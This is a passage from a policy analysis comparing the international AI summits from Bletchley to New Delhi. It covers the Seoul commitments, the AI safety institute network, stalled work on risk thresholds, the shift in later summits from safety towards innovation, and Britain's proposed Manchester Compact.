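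China attended in person, with representatives from government, companies, universities and civil society, and took part in the ministers' discussions, but it signed neither the Ministerial Statement nor the Statement of Intent. The UK government gave no reason and said it looked forward to working with China further. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the company pledges at Seoul, so the missing signatures do not amount to a rejection of the whole process. But any thresholds that came out of the Ministerial Statement would have begun without the agreement of a country that builds frontier models.

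### What became of the thresholds

The OECD was working on the same question. In the summer of 2024, its *Seeking your views* consultation asked the public whether thresholds based on computing power made sense, what the alternatives were, and what developers should have to do when a system crossed a threshold. The EU's AI Act already uses such a threshold, placing extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. This figure is easy to check, but it measures the size of a training run and is a weak indicator of what the finished model can do. The threshold also applies only in the EU.

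On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the OECD and the British institute held an official side event on risk thresholds. The programme for the event, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), cites the ministers' ambition from Seoul. The speakers included people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear safety field. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the organisers' summary of the discussion, explains why the method that works in aviation is difficult to apply to AI. The US aviation regulator allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier models are new, have many uses and come with little data on past accidents, so nobody can calculate a comparable figure with much confidence. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds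 for it.

A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose governments agree that a model may cause at most one additional biological attack every 50 years. Evaluators estimate that 200 people a year would try to use it for an attack, that 5% of them would get past its safeguards, and that its help would raise the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points for each person who did. That comes to 0.01 additional attacks a year, or one a century, so the model passes. If 2,000 people a year tried, the same model would cause one additional attack a decade and fail. Laboratory tests can help estimate how much the model's advice raises the chance of success, but not how many people would try.

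The organisers ended their summary with open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argues that Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises and instead "ignored them entirely". That overlooks the side event, but the complaint about the result is fair, because the governments had hoped for proposals to consider and the event ended with experts asking for more research.

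By August 2025, it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how anyone should set them, according to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported on a survey of 166 experts and on the public consultation, both from late summer or autumn 2024. Governments do not appear to have set a shared threshold since. The network's 2026 guidance helps evaluators measure what a model can do, but it does not tell them what result would be too dangerous.

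### A lasting network with little authority

The network is arguably the most durable thing governments started at Seoul. It has kept the same members for two years, through a change of administration in Washington, and it has produced guidance that outside evaluators can use. The OECD's *Safer together* called it "one of the most promising initiatives" for coordinating AI safety work across borders, but also questioned whether such an ambitious project could succeed.

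Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that Britain's commitment to AI safety proved fragile and gave way to American priorities. Britain, the United States and the network all made similar name changes within a year, which partly supports this argument. But Britain made its change four months before the United States, and its institute continued to test models for severe risks.

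The American institute was more exposed to politics. In October 2024, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others asked Congress to authorise the institute in law before the end of the year. Eight months later, a new commerce secretary could still change its name and priorities by announcement. Nothing in the Statement of Intent would have prevented the administration from closing it or withdrawing it from the network.

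The network probably lasted partly because its members had to do so little. Sharing test methods takes some staff time, whereas agreeing on a threshold could oblige a government to act against one of its own companies. The institutes made progress on test methods, but governments made almost none on thresholds. Wählisch's question about Germany therefore also remains open for the other members. Neither the Statement of Intent nor the network's mission statement contains a procedure for warning the other countries or stopping the release if an institute finds a serious risk in a model.

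## Why Seoul drew less attention and whether it aimed lower

The Seoul summit drew less attention than Bletchley, but it produced the company pledges, the institute network and the promise on thresholds. Attendance and press coverage do not show whether it was also less ambitious, which depends on what the participants agreed to do.

Five days before the Paris summit, Neuillé (2025) wrote in *From Safety To Action*, published by Tech Policy Press, that Seoul had "a lower attendance and reach" than Bletchley but still produced "significant announcements". Neuillé lists announcements about safety institutes in Japan, South Korea and Canada, and about the EU AI Office's place in the network. The list omits the company pledges, as the outlet's digest had in 2024, and includes Japan's institute although it had launched three months before Seoul.

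Neuillé also refers to "China's absence at the last event in Seoul", but China took part, as Giardini and colleagues had reported in the same outlet.

### How the two meetings compared

Both summits lasted two days. At Seoul, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired an online session for leaders on 21 May, and ministers met in person the next day. According to CSIS, the hosts used the same invitation list as Bletchley and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting. South Korea held a separate conference, the AI Global Forum, at the same venue on the second day, with mostly the same participants.

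| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two days | Two days |
| Leaders' session | In person | Online |
| Ministers' meeting | In person | In person |
| Signatories of the broadest government text | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU |
| China | Attended and signed | Attended but did not sign |

Attendance is harder to compare. TechRepublic counted representatives of 20 governments, the European Commission and the United Nations. But 27 countries signed the ministers' text, so either some governments signed without sending anyone or the count is too low. CSIS reports that attendance was down and news coverage "a bit lower", but gives no figures for either.

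Just before the summit, the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker wrote in Fast Company Middle East's *The global AI safety movement is already dead* that Canada and the Netherlands would not send representatives, but both countries stayed in the process. The Netherlands signed the ministers' text, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* lists the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, among the leaders who agreed to set up the institute network. Both reports about Canada could be accurate, because a leader could join by video without sending a delegation.

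Seoul was also bound to draw less attention because it came second. Bletchley was the first summit of its kind, and Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on stage. Sunak called a general election on the second day of the Seoul summit, which probably reduced the summit's coverage in Britain.

### A dying movement or a planned interim meeting

Stokel-Walker drew a much larger conclusion from the shorter guest list, arguing that a united global movement for AI safety had "died before it even got started". Igor Szpotakowski, a researcher in AI law at Newcastle University, told him that other leaders did not seem to consider Britain and South Korea influential enough. Szpotakowski also thought political tensions were making AI regulation more regional. The EU had its AI Act and US senators had their roadmap, so global summits risked duplicating work already under way.

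CSIS replied that lower attendance was "to be expected at an event billed as a 'mini summit'". Stokel-Walker had already acknowledged that the "mini virtual summit" label explained some of the absences. UKTN's *Seoul summit must spotlight AI inclusivity crisis* (2024), a guest article published the day before the summit, also predicted a "notably more muted affair" but said the organisers had always intended a smaller version of Bletchley.

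The disagreement is therefore about whether the small format was a symptom of fading interest. The timing favours CSIS's view that it was not. Interest had not had time to fade when Britain announced at Bletchley that a small online summit would follow within six months and a full one in France later.

Stokel-Walker's article also quotes Szpotakowski as expecting "no major announcements from political leaders or companies", but sixteen companies announced their pledges on the first day. Philip Torr, an Oxford professor who had co-written an open letter in *Science* with other AI experts, asked governments to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". The companies came closer to meeting that request than the governments did. Szpotakowski's point about regional regulation has proved more accurate, since the binding rules on frontier AI have come from places such as the EU and California,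 not from the summits.

### Too broad, too closed or too focused on the future

Critics of the summit's ambition had three main complaints, and they did not all want the same thing.

Some thought the hosts had made the agenda too broad by adding innovation and inclusivity, and had given up what set Bletchley apart from the many other international meetings on AI. CSIS, which otherwise defended the summit, thought this criticism had "some merit". Yoon argued in the opening speech that a wider scope would help to "promote AI standards and governance at the global level". The agreements suggest that the extra themes took up space in the declarations but did not displace the safety work. The scientific report, the Statement of Intent and the company pledges were about safety, and the ministers' most specific language was about severe risks.

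According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*, civil society groups and trade unions had complained after Bletchley about the exclusion of workers. The governments behind the Seoul Declaration responded by promising to "actively" include a wide range of groups in discussions about AI. But Freshfields describes the summit's "inclusivity" theme as sharing the opportunities and benefits of AI fairly, which a government can do without including these groups in its decisions.

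In Tech Policy Press, Hickok and colleagues criticise representation across the whole summit series. They describe a "participation paradox": organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak but exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. Two of the four authors work for the Global Network Initiative, one works for the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, and the fourth is that centre's executive director. Both organisations held an event alongside the New Delhi summit and want a larger role for groups like theirs, so they have first-hand knowledge and a stake in the outcome. The article describes how Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi handled participation but not how Seoul did, so it is weak evidence about Seoul.

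A third group of critics thought governments were concentrating on the wrong risks. Chen had made this argument in Tech Policy Press after Bletchley, on behalf of workers and others whom AI was already harming. After Seoul, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* found that technology experts and civil society groups welcomed the expansion of safety research and scientific cooperation, but had similar doubts about which risks governments were putting first. The Washington Times reported that the summit had left out a different risk, the use of AI as a weapon in the rivalry between democracies and authoritarian states. Russia did not take part in the summit.

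The complaints about breadth and about present harms conflict. An agenda limited to severe risks from frontier models would have pleased the people who feared dilution but confirmed Chen's fears. Adding surveillance, working conditions and discrimination would have eased Chen's fears but displeased the first group. The hosts did widen the agenda, but they did so to promote innovation, which did little for either group. The complaint about representation is compatible with both, although including more unions and rights groups would probably have moved the discussion towards present harms.

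### What Seoul added to Bletchley

Governments signed one declaration at Bletchley and three agreements at Seoul, where the companies also made their pledges. The number of documents is weak evidence that Seoul aimed higher, since governments partly used it to reaffirm what they had already said. The deadlines are better evidence, because Bletchley set none, while at Seoul companies accepted one for their safety frameworks and ministers hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds by the next summit.

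By that measure, Seoul aimed higher than Bletchley. Governments failed to produce the thresholds, and companies faced no penalties. These are serious weaknesses in delivery and enforcement, but they don't make the summit's goals less ambitious.

Seoul drew narrower support, since China did not sign and the leaders' declaration had only eleven signatories. Specific language was easier to agree on in a smaller and friendlier group, which explains some of the gain in detail.

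Later assessments of both summits were mostly favourable. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes "remarkable progress in a short time", and Soder's *AI Action summit in Paris* refers to "notable successes". Both were written shortly before the Paris summit to set out what was at stake there, and both credit the series as a whole. But Soder's first example, a joint declaration by the United States and China, came only from Bletchley.

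### Paris: a bigger summit with less about safety

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its five themes were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. Before the summit, One World Trust's *The AI Safety Summit Process* criticised this arrangement as falling short on both imminent and existential risks. This was a much stronger complaint about dilution than anyone had made about Seoul.

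The French organisers were open about the change. Neuillé quotes Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy on AI, who thought that talk of safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and holds people back. Bouverot added that the word "action" was meant to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet". Neuillé thought the French strategy could bring significant benefits but risked "diluting the progress made by the prior summits". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* calls the result a "significant narrative shift" from safety to adoption. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concludes that competition had become the guiding aim of AI policy.

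Tech Policy Press covered the Paris summit far more heavily than Seoul, with at least six headlines in January and February 2025 compared with none for Seoul. The outlet was also adding editors at the time, so the importance of the Paris summit does not fully explain the increase.

*Paths Diverge at the Paris AI Action Summit* (Hendrix, 2025) is a podcast episode made up largely of recordings from Paris and Washington. In it, Hendrix concluded that countries were "moving decisively toward innovation and exploitation of this technology". US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that such conferences were often "too self-conscious, too risk-averse" and warned other governments against tightening rules on American technology companies. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen defended the AI Act but promised to cut red tape, and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment.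 Hendrix referred to a "supposed tension" between regulation and innovation, which suggests some doubt about how leaders were framing the choice. The episode traces the series back to Bletchley but never names Seoul or mentions the safety frameworks that companies had promised to publish by the week of the Paris summit.

More than 70 countries and other parties signed the final statement, including China, India, Brazil, Canada and the EU, but the United States and Britain did not. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* contrasts Britain's refusal with its earlier support for AI safety, and notes that the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not attend and had published an AI plan that barely mentioned safety. But the British government said it declined partly because the statement did not deal adequately with national security, which is a different objection from Vance's.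 The statement also said little about severe risks, so refusing to sign it is poor evidence that a government has stopped caring about them.

### New Delhi: more signatures and more access

India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 90 countries signed its declaration, including the United States and China.

| Summit | Signatories of the broadest government text | United States | China |
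|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, 2025 | More than 70 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 90 | Signed | Signed |

Hickok and colleagues report that the New Delhi declaration was widely welcomed for its focus on sovereignty, wider access to AI and locally useful innovation. They argue that it falls short on human rights and has no mechanism for tracking the voluntary promises. They also credit India with real changes. The summit was the first in a country of the "Global Majority", the parts of the world, mostly outside the West, where more than 80% of people live. India also set up working groups, put civil society sessions on the main programme and let in the general public.

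But these groups had little influence on the outcome. The organisers did not allow civil society to attend on the day the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke to heads of state and senior executives. According to Hickok and colleagues, the lasting image of the summit was of Modi holding hands with the heads of mostly American technology companies, all of them men. They compare the summits to industry trade shows.

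Tech Policy Press ran about nine headlines on the New Delhi summit in February and March 2026. Several were openly sceptical, including a prediction of "little more than spectacle" and a warning that New Delhi could lose an opportunity. The outlet's attention to the series therefore grew as the summits moved away from frontier safety. This fits its broader interest in technology and democracy, since it had more to write about once the agenda included sovereignty, market power and the distribution of benefits.

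### Whether the decline began at Seoul

A decline could be dated to Seoul because its hosts dropped "safety" from the title and added other themes, and France then went much further in the same direction. CSIS reported shortly after Seoul that the French summit already had its new name and that officials expected safety to be one of five topics. That was months before Donald Trump won the US election, so the change of government cannot have caused the original French plan, though it did help shape the Paris summit.

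But France had reasons for its choice that didn't depend on Seoul, including its ambition to attract investment and support the AI company Mistral. Neuillé notes that it had already pushed to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. Even if the hosts in Seoul had kept a narrow agenda, France could have changed it.

The number of signatories more than tripled between Seoul and New Delhi, and civil society gained better access, but the focus on specific measures against severe risks from frontier AI weakened. By that standard, Seoul looks more like the high point of the series than the start of its decline, though it also made the wider agenda seem normal.

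### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Hickok and colleagues point out that Switzerland's role was only confirmed in New Delhi, and that as of March 2026 nobody had confirmed the United Arab Emirates' announcement that it would co-host in 2027 and host in 2028. The series has no secretariat or agreed way of choosing hosts, so each country can largely set its own agenda. This makes it hard for outside groups to plan ahead and helps explain how the subject could change so much between Seoul and Paris. GovAI had urged governments to use the Paris summit to secure the future of the series, because "early momentum alone will not sustain it".

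Britain is now pursuing an agreement on control of AI through the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will seek during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

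The Seoul pledges also covered disclosure and outside checks, but companies made those pledges. Burnham wants governments to agree on these measures, in a group that includes Russia, which was not at Seoul, and China, which did not sign there. The compact is still only a proposal. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026), Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, so Britain may enter the negotiations without a law of its own to offer as a model.
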